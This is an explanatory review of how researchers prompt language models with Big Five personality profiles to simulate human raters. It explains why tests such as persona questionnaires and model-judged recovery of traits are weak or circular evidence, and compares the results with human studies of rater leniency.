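# Simulating human raters with Big Five personality traits, and whether the simulated traits match real behaviour

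## What a Big Five rater persona is and what would make it valid

A Big Five rater persona is a short personality description that a researcher puts in the prompt of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, so that the model will rate things as a person with that personality would. The Big Five are broad traits psychologists use to describe how people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, a researcher might describe a student who trusts others and gets nervous easily, then give the model a paragraph of feedback on a school biology answer and ask it to rate the feedback's clarity from 1 to 3. If the model returns a 2, the researcher treats that as the rating a trusting, anxious student would have given.

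In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) used six models to simulate learners' ratings from the profiles of 321 first-year high-school students in Japan. The students had completed a 70-item personality questionnaire and rated feedback on their own biology answers on six criteria, so the simulated ratings could be compared with real ones. The researchers note that most earlier simulations of learners lacked this comparison.

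Researchers simulate people largely to save money and time. Studies with real learners are slow and expensive, and learners vary so much in knowledge and attitude that a small sample misses many kinds of them. Some people are also hard to recruit whatever the budget. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, mention research on psychopathy and narcissism, where high scorers are rare and the subject is sensitive.

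Other researchers want variety of opinion more than savings. *Seeing Differently* (2026), which does not use the Big Five, had a formalist, a social-historical and an iconographic critic persona score 1,069 artworks on twelve qualities, and the three personas' scores differed on all twelve. With that many artworks, even slight differences pass a significance test. It is also easy to make personas disagree, and their disagreement does not show that human critics of those schools disagree on the same artworks and qualities.

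### Where the five traits come from

The Big Five model started from the lexical hypothesis, the assumption that the differences between people that matter in social life have ended up as words. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes how researchers got from those words to five traits. In 1936, Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms for describing people from an unabridged English dictionary. Cattell took the 4,500 that named traits and cut them to 35 variables, mainly because 1940s computers could not handle more. In 1961, Tupes and Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples using factor analysis, a method that finds sets of descriptions that tend to apply to the same people. They found five such sets and nothing else of consequence. Goldberg later repeated the exercise with 1,710 adjectives, without relying on Cattell's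 selection, and found the same five.

Questionnaire research led to the same five traits. Costa and McCrae had an inventory for neuroticism, extraversion and openness, noticed in 1983 that it covered three of the five, and added scales for the other two. "Big" refers to each trait's breadth. Extraversion, for example, covers energy, dominance, sociability, expressiveness and good cheer, so two people with the same score can behave quite differently.

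The five traits do not replicate equally well across languages. John and colleagues judge the evidence weakest for the fifth factor, openness, which appears as intellect in German and as something closer to unconventionality in Dutch and Italian. *Construction of a personality trait prediction model based on color perception preference* cites research in which only three of the five replicated fully across fourteen sets of trait words. The weaker evidence for openness matters particularly for simulated raters of art, because the trait's definition includes artistic interest.

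### From ten answers to a trait score

Most trait scores come from questionnaires with 10 to 300 items. The ten-item BFI-10, for example, takes about 80 seconds. It has two statements for each trait, one for each end of the scale, and people rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Counts as answered | Counts in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
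| Openness | curious, imaginative, drawn to art | has an active imagination | has few artistic interests |
| Conscientiousness | disciplined, persistent, reliable | does a thorough job | tends to be lazy |
| Extraversion | sociable, active, talkative | is outgoing, sociable | is reserved |
| Agreeableness | trusting, cooperative, yielding | is generally trusting | tends to find fault with others |
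| Neuroticism | nervous, anxious, insecure | gets nervous easily | is relaxed, handles stress well |

Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2012), in *Eine kurze Skala zur Messung der fünf Dimensionen der Persönlichkeit*, score each trait by subtracting one of its two answers from 6 and averaging the result with the other answer. Someone who answers 4 to "outgoing" and 2 to "reserved" has an extraversion score of (4 + (6 − 2)) / 2 = 4. The direction of the answer scale needs checking every time. In GESIS's *BFI-10 English Items*, a survey version from the German social science institute, 1 means "strongly agree", so the same rule would give this person a 2, an introvert's score.

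A raw score means little without the population behind it. Among the 1,134 German adults in Rammstedt and colleagues' reference sample, average neuroticism was 2.42 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so a 4 lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean: a very anxious person. Average conscientiousness was 4.15. A 4 there is slightly below average, though a model that reads "conscientiousness: 4 out of 5" in a prompt may well take it for a high score. (How researchers word such prompts is the subject of the next section.)

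A ten-item test also measures traits only roughly. In a journal article with the same German title, Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2013) report giving the test twice, some weeks apart, and finding that the two sets of scores correlated at .56 on average. The correlations were lowest for agreeableness (.50) and neuroticism (.49), the traits of the trusting, anxious student.

Even a perfect score would describe only an average tendency. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* tracked people's levels of extraversion, agreeableness and other traits from moment to moment, and found that 48 to 58 per cent of the variation was between people and the rest was within them. Some of the variation within people follows a pattern. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews research on Dutch students in which each person's own reactions to particular situations accounted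 for about 20 per cent of the variance in each trait, as much as their general level did. For example, one person is agreeable in a quarrel but disagreeable over a board game, and another is the reverse. A trait score therefore gives only a general expectation of how someone will behave when rating a stranger's essay.

### A simple model of a rating

All this fits into a small equation:

rating = item quality + rater's leaning + noise

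Item quality is what raters on average would give the item. The leaning is the rater's severity or leniency, the amount by which this person tends to score below or above other raters on the same items. Noise is whatever would change if the same person rated the same item again. The leaning has two parts:

rater's leaning = trait effect × trait score + everything else about that rater

Here the trait score is in standard deviations from the mean, and the trait effect is the change in rating for each standard deviation. With five traits there are five such products, but this invented example uses only agreeableness. A piece of feedback has quality 2.2 on the three-point scale, the student rating it is 1.3 standard deviations above average in agreeableness, and the trait effect is 0.1. The student is also a strict marker for reasons unconnected with agreeableness, which lowers the rating by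 0.3. The expected rating is 2.2 + (1.3 × 0.1) − 0.3, or 2.03.

"Everything else" is likely to be the larger part. A later section covers trait effects on ratings, but the BFI-10's correlations with other behaviour give an idea of their size. In Rammstedt and colleagues' German sample, admitting to riding without a ticket correlated at −.24 with conscientiousness and −.10 with agreeableness. Even conscientiousness leaves over 90 per cent of the differences between people unexplained.

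For a simulated rater the equation has the same form:

simulated rating = item quality as the model scores it + simulated trait effect × trait score + everything else in the persona + the model's own noise

A valid Big Five rater persona must match human raters in three ways. The first is the trait's effect on ratings, in both direction and size. If agreeable people rate 0.1 higher and agreeable personas rate 0.6 higher, the simulation gets the direction right but makes the effect six times too large. The wording of the questionnaire can cause this error. One of the two agreeableness items is "tends to find fault with others", and a model with that sentence in its prompt can take it literally and mark everything down, regardless of how disagreeable people fill in feedback forms. Measurement error can also make the simulated effect too large. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .50, the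 effect per standard deviation of measured score is only about 70% of the effect per standard deviation of the trait itself, but the prompt presents the score to the model as exact.

The between-rater spread, meaning how much raters differ from one another on the same items, has to match too. This is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. Suppose "everything else" has a standard deviation of 0.3 among people and the trait effect is 0.1. Human leanings then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), about 0.32. Personas that differ only in that one trait, with the correct effect, have a spread of 0.1, so the panel's raters look nearly identical. A researcher can widen the spread by exaggerating the trait in the prompt, but reaching 0.32 makes the trait effect three times too large. Matching both the effect and the spread requires more information about each rater. Wang and colleagues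 start from the complaint that simulated people lack human diversity, and address it by giving the model whole interview transcripts.

Finally, the simulation should rank items in the same order as people do, so the feedback that people find clearest should also get the highest simulated rating for clarity. It is a smaller problem if the model rates every item too high by the same amount, because a researcher with some human ratings can subtract the difference.

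The equation leaves out personal taste. It gives each rater one leaning for all items, but an open person may like abstract paintings more than other people do and portraits no more than they do. In that case, the trait effect has to vary with the kind of item. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) concludes from five raters that taste in art is highly individual, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Models trained on one rater predicted other raters about as well as they predicted that rater, or only slightly worse, and with some 140 examples per rater they may not have learned anyone's taste. The same models were much better at predicting the average of the five raters, as one would expect from the equation, because averaging partly cancels noise and leanings.

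### Passing a personality test is not enough

The most common check on a persona tests none of those three things. A researcher assigns the model a high neuroticism score, gives it a personality questionnaire, and sees whether it scores high on neuroticism. This is a check of convergent validity, the agreement between two measures of the same trait. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used the standard psychological form of this check, correlating models' scores on a 300-item inventory with their scores on a 44-item one. It also required discriminant validity, which means that a test of extraversion should correlate much less with a test of agreeableness than with another test of extraversion.

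Behavioural validity also requires a trait score to predict the same behaviour in simulated raters as it does in people. Psychologists call this criterion validity, but they also use that term when the criterion is another questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues used eleven other psychological tests as their criteria, so a model could meet their standard just by answering test items. They acknowledge that a model that reliably gives agreeable answers may not behave agreeably in other tasks.

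There are good reasons to think the gap is wide. If a model has just read "you get nervous easily" and then agrees that it gets nervous easily, its answer shows only that it understood the prompt. *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling personality in model output, adds that the standard questionnaire items may be in the models' training data and that scores shift with prompt wording and answer format.

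Recovering a trait from free conversation is a harder test of the same kind. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) compares chatbots as advisers in mental-health crises, using simulated help-seekers with set questionnaire profiles. An independent judge model recovered the profiles from the dialogue, and the paper treats this as its justification for using the simulated help-seekers. The result shows that the dialogue reflects the profiles, but real people with those profiles might seek help quite differently, and this test cannot detect that.

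Testing behavioural validity also requires a human result for comparison, which often doesn't exist. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), the study that produced the biology ratings, says there has been little research on how learners' personality affects the way they receive generated feedback.

### Matching the group, matching the person

A group-level match is agreement after averaging over raters, while an individual-level match requires each simulated rater to agree with the particular person it stands for. Suppose Aiko rates a piece of feedback 1 and Ren rates it 3. A simulated pair that returns 3 for Aiko and 1 for Ren, or 2 for both, matches the group average of 2 but neither person's rating. Furuhashi and colleagues test for both kinds of match. They average scores within each of 36 combinations of criterion and feedback type, and separately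 compare individual ratings student by student.

The level that matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between two styles of feedback for a whole school needs simulated ratings that match the group's, while someone tailoring feedback to Aiko needs ratings that match hers. The match to Aiko can never be perfect, because she would not give identical ratings twice.

Neither group-level nor individual-level agreement isolates the trait effect. When the equation is averaged over a representative group, the trait term disappears, because trait scores in standard deviations have a mean of zero. A group-level match is therefore no evidence that the traits work as they do in people. If adding trait descriptions brings the group average closer to the human one, the more likely reason is an overall shift in ratings, such as the persona text making a model that rates generously rate more strictly.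 At the individual level, a panel could have exactly the right trait effect and still miss most individuals by a wide margin because of the "everything else" term.

At both levels researchers mostly report two numbers. Spearman's rank correlation compares orderings. It is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items identically, −1 when the rankings are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)) for n items. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the scores, ignoring sign, so lower is better. An invented example with three pieces of feedback shows how far apart they can be:

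| | Students | Generous panel | Backwards panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback A | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Feedback B | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Feedback C | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Spearman correlation with students | | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The generous panel scores everything 0.6 too high but would still pick the right feedback, while the backwards panel has less than half that error and would pick the worst. A panel that gave 2.2 to all three would have the lowest error, 0.13, but would not rank them. Similar things happen with real models. When Furuhashi and colleagues added students' traits to the prompts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, its average scores moved closer to the students' but its ordering got much worse.

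The trait effect needs a separate calculation, which compares the slope of ratings against trait scores for the students with the slope for their simulated counterparts.

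## How trait scores are turned into simulated raters

Whether a researcher can compare those slopes depends on decisions made before the first rating. To build a panel of simulated raters, a researcher chooses trait scores for each rater, expresses them in a form the model can use, collects the ratings, and combines them. Engineers have put a lot of work into expressing the scores, but the choice of scores has more effect on what researchers can conclude.

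### Putting a trait into words

The simplest prompts use graded adjectives. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) randomly picked five adjectives for the desired end of each trait, then added "very" for a strong trait, "a bit" for a weak one and nothing for a moderate one. This gives only three levels on either side of neutral, so a student who scores 1.3 standard deviations above average in agreeableness must be described as either "trusting" or "very trusting".

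Numerical scores allow finer steps. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, wrote prompts that define each trait, describe how it shows in behaviour, and give a score out of 10, 25, 50 or 100. When they gave models random profiles and then a personality questionnaire, the 10-point scale produced the smallest errors in most settings, so the finer scales usually didn't help. They also moved one trait at a time from 0 to 90 while holding the others at 50. The questionnaire scores usually followed the assigned values, with correlations above .85. But with the shortest prompt, Llama-3-8B's openness correlated with the assigned value at .49 on one questionnaire and at −.24 on another. With so few data points, the −.24 amounts to no relationship.

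Rescaling a raw score gives the model no information about how that score compares with other people's. *FATE-5* converts scores linearly from 1–5 to 0–100. On that scale, a conscientiousness score of 4, which is slightly below average in the German sample, becomes 75 out of 100. Converting scores to percentiles first would show the model where each score ranks.

Other researchers give the model the questionnaire answers instead of a score. The prompt in *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) lists a participant's answers to 20 statements, such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree", and asks the model to answer other psychological scales as that person. This keeps information that a score loses. On the BFI-10, for example, someone who answers 4 to both "outgoing" and "reserved" gets the same extraversion score, 3, as someone who answers 2 to both. The drawback is again that a model can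 take the wording literally. When asked to judge a painting, it may treat "has few artistic interests" almost as an instruction.

The same form of prompt can also work better for one trait than for another. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that specifying a trait generally made it more visible in dialogues, most clearly for openness and neuroticism and less so for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Cho and Cheong found that Alpaca-7B, an older model, scored lower on neuroticism when prompted for the maximum (2.6 to 2.7 out of 5) than with no personality prompt (3.0). They suspect the cause is safety training, which discourages models from sounding anxious or angry. A trait's effect in a simulated panel can therefore be strong or weak for reasons unrelated to how people behave.

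### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Some methods alter the model itself. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model, training each one further on dialogues that show one end of one trait. They subtracted the original model's weights (its internal parameters) from each copy's and added the difference back in larger or smaller amounts. When they adjusted one trait at a time, questionnaire scores correlated with the amount added at above .9. When they adjusted all five traits at once, the correlation for the best version averaged .65, compared with .83 for the adjective prompts.

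They also asked the models to describe themselves in 300 words and measured the language. Word use correlated with the intended traits at only about .3, for both prompts and altered weights. A model can evidently answer a questionnaire like an introvert without writing much like one.

Another approach changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without changing its weights. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the direction in which activations change as a trait score rises, then shifted the model's activations along that direction. This changed which statements about itself the model picked from a list, but had little influence on open-ended text or when the prompt contained other context. That is discouraging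 for simulated raters, because a rating prompt always contains other context, namely the thing to rate.

*FATE-5* compares several of these methods directly. Its own method trains a small network to turn five trait scores into a "soft prompt", a string of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the prompt. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Human judges pick the speaker with more of the trait | Naturalness, human judges (0–100) | Error in questionnaire profile (0–100 scale) |
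|---|---|---|---|
| Trait scores in the prompt | 73% | 74 | 20.7 |
| Shifted activations | 79% | 20 | 28.8 |
| *FATE-5* | 79% | 68 | 10.5 |

Shifting activations made the trait easy to spot in conversation but made the conversation much less natural. On the questionnaire, it did no better than giving every trait a score of 50, which has an expected error of 28.9. Success on one kind of check is therefore weak evidence of success on the other.

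*FATE-5* has a small questionnaire error because part of its training rewards the model for giving the answers its assigned profile implies, which are found by running the questionnaire's scoring rule backwards. The test used different questionnaires, so the model had not memorised the answers, but it had learned to report its profile. This training also carried over into conversation. With it, model judges picked the right speaker 75% of the time. Without it, they did so 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

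All these comparisons score questionnaires or text. None of them shows which form of prompt makes a model rate more as people do.

### Collecting and combining the ratings

In the third step, the researcher gives the model a persona, an item and a scale, and records the number it returns. The main risk is mistaking the model's randomness for differences between raters. Models have a temperature setting that controls how much their output varies from run to run. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, gave a model a personality questionnaire without any persona. At temperature 0 every run produced the same profile, and at temperature 1 the profiles varied only slightly. Running one persona a hundred times produces a hundred ratings from a single simulated rater, and all the variation among them is noise. Having each persona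 rate each item several times lets the researcher separate this noise from differences between raters.

Researchers usually combine the personas' ratings by averaging them, so the result depends on who is on the panel. If each standard deviation of agreeableness raises a simulated rating by 0.1, and the personas are on average one standard deviation more agreeable than the population, the panel's mean rating will be 0.1 too high. Weighting the personas can correct this if the researcher knows how traits are distributed in the population.

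### Where the trait scores come from

Many studies invent the trait scores, as Cho and Cheong did with their random profiles. This lets a researcher learn about the model by setting any combination of traits, including ones that are rare in life, and measuring how far the ratings move. It doesn't show whether people's ratings move too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A method that finds effects nearly everywhere will also find the real ones, so a difference between agreeable and disagreeable personas is weak evidence that agreeable and disagreeable people rate differently.

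Drawing the scores from population statistics gives the panel a realistic mix of people, which it needs for its average or spread to represent a population's. The individual raters are still fictional, so none of them can be checked against a real person's ratings.

Trait scores can also be inferred from a real person's behaviour, such as social media posts or shopping records. Hu and colleagues, for instance, had a model write short personality sketches of users from their blog posts, tweets and Reddit submissions. There may well be other records of the person's behaviour to compare with the simulation, but the trait score is a model's guess, so errors in the guess are hard to separate from errors in the simulation. If researchers use the same records to infer the trait and to test the simulated behaviour, agreement is very weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

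The remaining option is to measure people's traits with a questionnaire and give their scores to the model. If the same people also rate the same items, the researcher can compare slopes, check for an individual-level match, and run a shuffled-trait control, which gives each persona someone else's scores to see whether the right ones help. The Japanese students in Furuhashi and colleagues' study supplied both scores and ratings. Without human ratings, these checks are impossible. Cho and Cheong, for example, measured 17 graduate students with a 120-item questionnaire, built a persona for each, and gave the personas the same questionnaire. The average error was about 1.8, compared with roughly 2.0 for random traits, so the personas were only slightly better than random at reproducing the students' questionnaire profiles. Even a perfect match would have shown only convergent validity.

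### The hundred synthetic art annotators

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, show what happens when invented traits are used in place of missing people, though they do not study personality itself. They want a small set of model "agents" that together cover the variety in a large human group. Each agent is a model whose prompt gives a few examples of one person's answers and asks it to answer new questions as that person would.

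To choose the agents, they represent every person and every agent as a point, so that those who answer alike lie close together, and define a representation gap:

gap = average, over all people, of the distance to the nearest agent

If three people are at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and two agents are at 0.5 and 5, the gap is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.33. Finding the best possible set of agents takes too long to compute, so one of their methods builds a candidate from each person's most telling answers, then adds candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the gap most. They prove that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction in the gap, after deductions for considering only one candidate per person and for candidates that imitate their person imperfectly.

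One of their three tests concerns the emotions that paintings evoke. They needed to know which annotator had said what, but existing datasets did not identify individual annotators, so they made 100 "synthetic humans". They drew trait values from normal distributions with various means and standard deviations, turned them into BFI-10 answers, and put the answers in a prompt telling Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, to act as a human who had taken the test. As each synthetic human, the model annotated 20 paintings by picking emotions from a list and explaining the choice in a few words. They then treated these annotations as the human population's, using ten paintings to build the agents and ten to test them.

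The list of 19 emotions, which comes from an earlier dataset about art, makes this problem worse because it includes "trust", "shyness", "agreeableness" and "disagreeableness". A persona whose prompt says it is "generally trusting" can answer with a word from its own description. One sample annotation lists sadness, pessimism and shyness, and calls the scene "a bit reserved and shy", which might describe either the painting or the persona.

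To check the finished agents' behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues had them take the BFI-10. They report that the agents' traits matched the average traits of the annotators they represented. For example, one agent that represented anxious, unconscientious annotators scored 4.66 on neuroticism and 1.38 on conscientiousness.

This is a real result, and a slightly surprising one, because the agents had never seen the trait scores. They had seen only a few annotations. The traits must have left enough of a mark on what Gemma3-27B wrote about the paintings for another model to pick it up. But the result concerns only what went into the first prompt and what came out at the end, as a little algebra shows. Say that a persona's neuroticism is t standard deviations above average and that the annotating model adds b fearful words for each one. The annotations then contain b × t extra fearful words. The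 model behind the agent reads them and works backwards, using its own assumption, b′, about how many fearful words a standard deviation of neuroticism is worth:

recovered score = (b × t) / b′

If the two models share the assumption, b and b′ cancel and the recovered score is t. They probably do share it, since the agents mostly ran on Gemma3-12B, a smaller version of the annotating model. Suppose b is 2, but anxious people actually use no more fearful words about paintings than anyone else. A persona with t = 1.5 produces three extra fearful words, and the second model divides by 2 to get 1.5. The recovered score is exactly right even though the human trait effect is zero. It would also be exactly right if the human effect were 2 or −2, because the formula doesn't include the human effect.

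A validation like this is circular because the standard of comparison rests on the same assumptions as the thing being tested, so the result is the same whether those assumptions are true or false. The simplest example is giving a persona a questionnaire about the traits in its prompt. The art test adds a step by having personas annotate 20 paintings, which makes the check harder to pass but no more informative about people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) describes the worst case in the simulation literature, in which researchers ask a model to evaluate its own believability. To avoid circularity, the art test would have needed real people to fill in the BFI-10 and annotate the same 20 paintings.

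None of this undermines the paper's main conclusion that careful selection gives better coverage of a group, because the other two tests use real people and no personality prompts. In one, the agents had to cover 50 school students who had answered 40 multiple-choice maths questions. With ten agents, the best selection method for each of six models left a gap of 0.30 to 0.35 on new questions, meaning that the nearest agent and the student differed in being right or wrong on about a third of them. Running a single agent ten times left a gap of 0.35 to 0.46. In the other test, with 500 Americans who had answered 77 survey questions about politics, the new methods again left a smaller gap than the alternatives. In the art test, the group being covered is a hundred versions of Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues disclose this in their table of datasets, which lists the source as "LLM-based annotators".

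### Realistic traits, unrealistic ratings

An older project, *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), came closer to drawing its profiles from real statistics than the project with the hundred profiles did. It built 1,586 simulated Americans to test whether chatbots can adapt to users with different values. The team started from census records of individuals, added Big Five profiles generated from the probabilities of a standard questionnaire, the BFI-2, and had GPT-4 fill in details and remove contradictions. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who gardens, votes Democrat and has "Openness: Extremely High" and "Agreeableness: Low".

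The personas' preferences have no such link to data. GPT-4 answered a question without seeing any persona, then rewrote its answer to suit one. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten version. When they had a model play the persona and choose, its choice matched this assumption 96% of the time. This is circular validation again, because a model, rather than a person, confirmed a model's guess about what the persona wants. The rewriting instructions also give all 1,586 personas the same preference: "The demographic prefers short answers." This may have been a way to stop length from deciding the comparison, but the preference came from the researchers, not the census.

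Castricato and colleagues had eighty participants each choose between answers on behalf of one persona, and GPT-4's choices agreed well with theirs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But participants had to answer as the persona would rather than from their own preferences, so the study shows that people and GPT-4 have similar ideas about what such a person would like. Those ideas could be accurate or a shared stereotype. Finding out would require asking real people who match the personas, such as 73-year-old retired managers. The researchers acknowledge that their feedback data may not perfectly mimic real preferences.

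Better population statistics would not have solved this, because they supply only the trait scores. The model still determines the simulated trait effect, which is how far those scores move the ratings. Realistic-looking ratings would not show that this effect is correct either. If trait scores are spread symmetrically around the mean, a trait effect of −0.1 gives the same distribution of ratings as one of 0.1, so the average and spread can be right even when agreeable raters give lower ratings instead of higher ones.

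In Hu and colleagues' study, matching personas to people's Big Five scores did little to make their other answers more realistic. They compared several public collections of personas with questionnaire data from a million people and found that none had a realistic distribution of Big Five scores. They then selected 5,000 personas from their own pool of more than 160,000 sketches of real people, choosing them so that a model playing them gave questionnaire answers similar to the human data. On the Big Five questionnaire, the selected set's average mismatch was 29% smaller than that of a random 5,000 from the same pool. On three other psychological questionnaires that were not used in the selection, it was only 5% smaller. Both the selected and the random sets did better than the public collections on those three questionnaires and on a set of social-science experiments. Most of that advantage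 came from using sketches of real people.

The combinations of traits were also inaccurate. In people, the five traits correlate with one another to some degree. The correlations in the selected set differed from the human ones by 0.42 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. For personas written by GPT-4o, the average difference was 1.04. A panel with the right numbers of anxious and conscientious raters can therefore still have far too many or far too few who are both.

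## What personality predicts about human raters

Psychologists have studied how raters' personalities affect the ratings they give mostly in workplaces, where pay and promotion depend on ratings, so a boss who rates too high or too low causes problems.

### The average over 21 studies

A 2015 meta-analysis by Harari, Rudolph and Laginess pooled the results of earlier studies on raters' Big Five traits and the job performance ratings they give. McNeal (2019) reports the main results in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*. Across 21 studies, agreeableness correlated with higher ratings at .25, and extraversion and emotional stability at .12 each. Conscientiousness also correlated with higher ratings, at .10, although many researchers had expected conscientious raters to be strict. It made no difference once the other traits were taken into account. Openness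 had no effect, according to a university press release carried by Lab Manager (2014).

A correlation of .25 means a rater one standard deviation above average in agreeableness gives ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. McNeal writes these correlations as ρ, which in meta-analysis usually means they have been corrected for measurement error. If so, questionnaire scores would predict ratings a little less well than these figures suggest.

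Diaz, in *Personality and rater bias*, cites the same meta-analysis for a larger claim, that the Big Five explain 6% to 22% of the variance in performance ratings. The lower figure matches the variance explained by agreeableness alone (.25², or about 6%). The upper figure presumably comes from particular kinds of study, because the four traits' average correlations would account for only 10% of the variance even if the traits were unrelated to one another.

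These correlations don't support two other claims in the press release: that agreeable managers' ratings are inaccurate, and that conscientious and open supervisors probably give the most accurate ones. Agreeable managers may have staff who perform better, since managers influence how their staff perform, as McNeal notes. A trait that doesn't raise or lower ratings on average may also go with ratings that are much too high for some people and much too low for others. Separating leniency from real differences in performance requires several raters for each person, or raters who each see many people.

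### Agreeable raters are lenient, conscientious ones unpredictable

In *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017) used several raters for each person. At a workshop for a Hong Kong estate agency, 72 staff rated colleagues on how often they did 16 things that good agents do, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). A rater's leniency was the difference between the ratings they gave and the average that other people gave the same colleagues. People chose their own raters, so friends are probably overrepresented among them.

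Griffin and Wilson (2010) studied interviews at an Australian medical school in *Interviewer bias in medical student selection*. Applicants went through a series of eight-minute interviews, each with a different interviewer. Every interviewer saw 20 applicants, enough for differences between applicants to largely average out. The researchers repeated the study a year later.

Researchers often cite an older study, *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency* (Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova, 2000), as evidence that conscientious raters are stricter. In the study, 111 students evaluated their peers, and students high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness gave the most generous ratings.

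These are the correlations between each trait and how high people rated:

| Trait | 21 studies pooled | Students, 2000 | Estate agents, 2017 | Interviewers, 2006 | Interviewers, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .25 | .33 | .24 | .26 | .24 |
| Extraversion | .12 | | .31 | −.06 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness | .10 | −.37 | .24 | .09 | −.06 |
| Neuroticism | −.12 | | −.22 | −.08 | −.25 |
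| Openness | no effect | | .13 | −.01 | .00 |

The effect of agreeableness has the same direction across the whole row. The estate agents' result is weaker than it looks, because the agreeableness scale had a reliability of only .49 and the trait had no significant effect once the researchers analysed all five traits together.

For conscientiousness, however, the gap between −.37 and .24 is about four standard errors, far too wide for chance. McNeal notes that the negative results come from a single group of researchers, who have found them repeatedly, while others have found little or nothing. The kind of rating or the kind of rater may matter. A simulated rater that marks strictly because its prompt calls it conscientious would match Bernardin's students and contradict the estate agents, and nobody could say in advance which group it should match.

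The effects are small when measured in points on the rating scale. Among the estate agents, leniency had a standard deviation of 0.34, so ratings were 0.08 points higher for each standard deviation of agreeableness (.24 × 0.34) and 0.11 higher for each standard deviation of extraversion. For the interviewers, who also used a five-point scale, the agreeableness effect was roughly 0.1 in both years. A tenth of a point per standard deviation is a reasonable first guess at the effect of a trait in human raters. A simulated panel in which each standard deviation of agreeableness adds half a point almost certainly exaggerates the effect.

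In 2006, differences between interviewers accounted for 16% of the variance in applicants' scores, averaged over the nine interviews. Interviewers' agreeableness explained about 7% of those differences, so it accounted for only about 1% of the total variance in scores.

### The same trait in a different situation

Agreeable people may rate generously because they dislike conflict. If so, the effect should depend on whether there is anyone to fall out with.

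Randall and Sharples, in *The impact of rater agreeableness and rating context*, tested this with 230 British government employees. Each read half a page about a manager who had performed badly and rated him from 1 to 9 on initiative, profitability and staff well-being. Most first met the "manager", an actor, and expected to give him the feedback face to face. Half of this group also expected to work with him afterwards. The researchers also varied the manager's self-rating, from accurately low to far too high.

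Agreeableness correlated with the three ratings at .37, .49 and .41, well above the pooled average. The prospect of working together also raised ratings. It added 0.43 points to the profitability rating, nearly as much as one standard deviation of agreeableness (0.44). Agreeable raters did not respond more strongly to the prospect than disagreeable ones, although the researchers had predicted they would.

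In a control group of 20 people who did not expect a meeting, agreeableness did not significantly predict ratings. Randall and Sharples conclude that face-to-face feedback is necessary for agreeableness to affect ratings, but the group was too small to show this. With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed about .44 to be significant, so they would probably have missed a true correlation of .3.

The estate agents are a partial counterexample. Their ratings were anonymous and didn't affect pay, yet agreeableness still went with leniency. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a habit of kindness that doesn't depend on others knowing about it, but their evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval runs from .01 to .45.

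Studies seem to conflict on how accountability changes the effect of personality on ratings. In the pooled studies, according to Lab Manager, personality mattered much less when managers had to justify their ratings. McNeal describes a 2016 study with the same pattern, in which agreeable raters were lenient only when accountability was low. But high accountability in that study included having to discuss the rating with the person rated, and Randall and Sharples found a large effect under that same condition. They also cite an earlier experiment by Yun and colleagues, which found the strongest link with agreeableness when raters expected to give feedback in person. Having to defend a rating with evidence may restrain agreeable people, while merely having to face the person rated makes them more lenient. None of these studies tested the two separately.

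The purpose of a rating affects how everyone rates. McNeal cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which ratings for pay or promotion were a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. That difference is larger than the effect of one standard deviation of agreeableness. Cheng and colleagues mention Uber riders who give drivers high ratings because they know that a driver whose average falls below 4.6 may lose the job, which disagreeable riders presumably know too.

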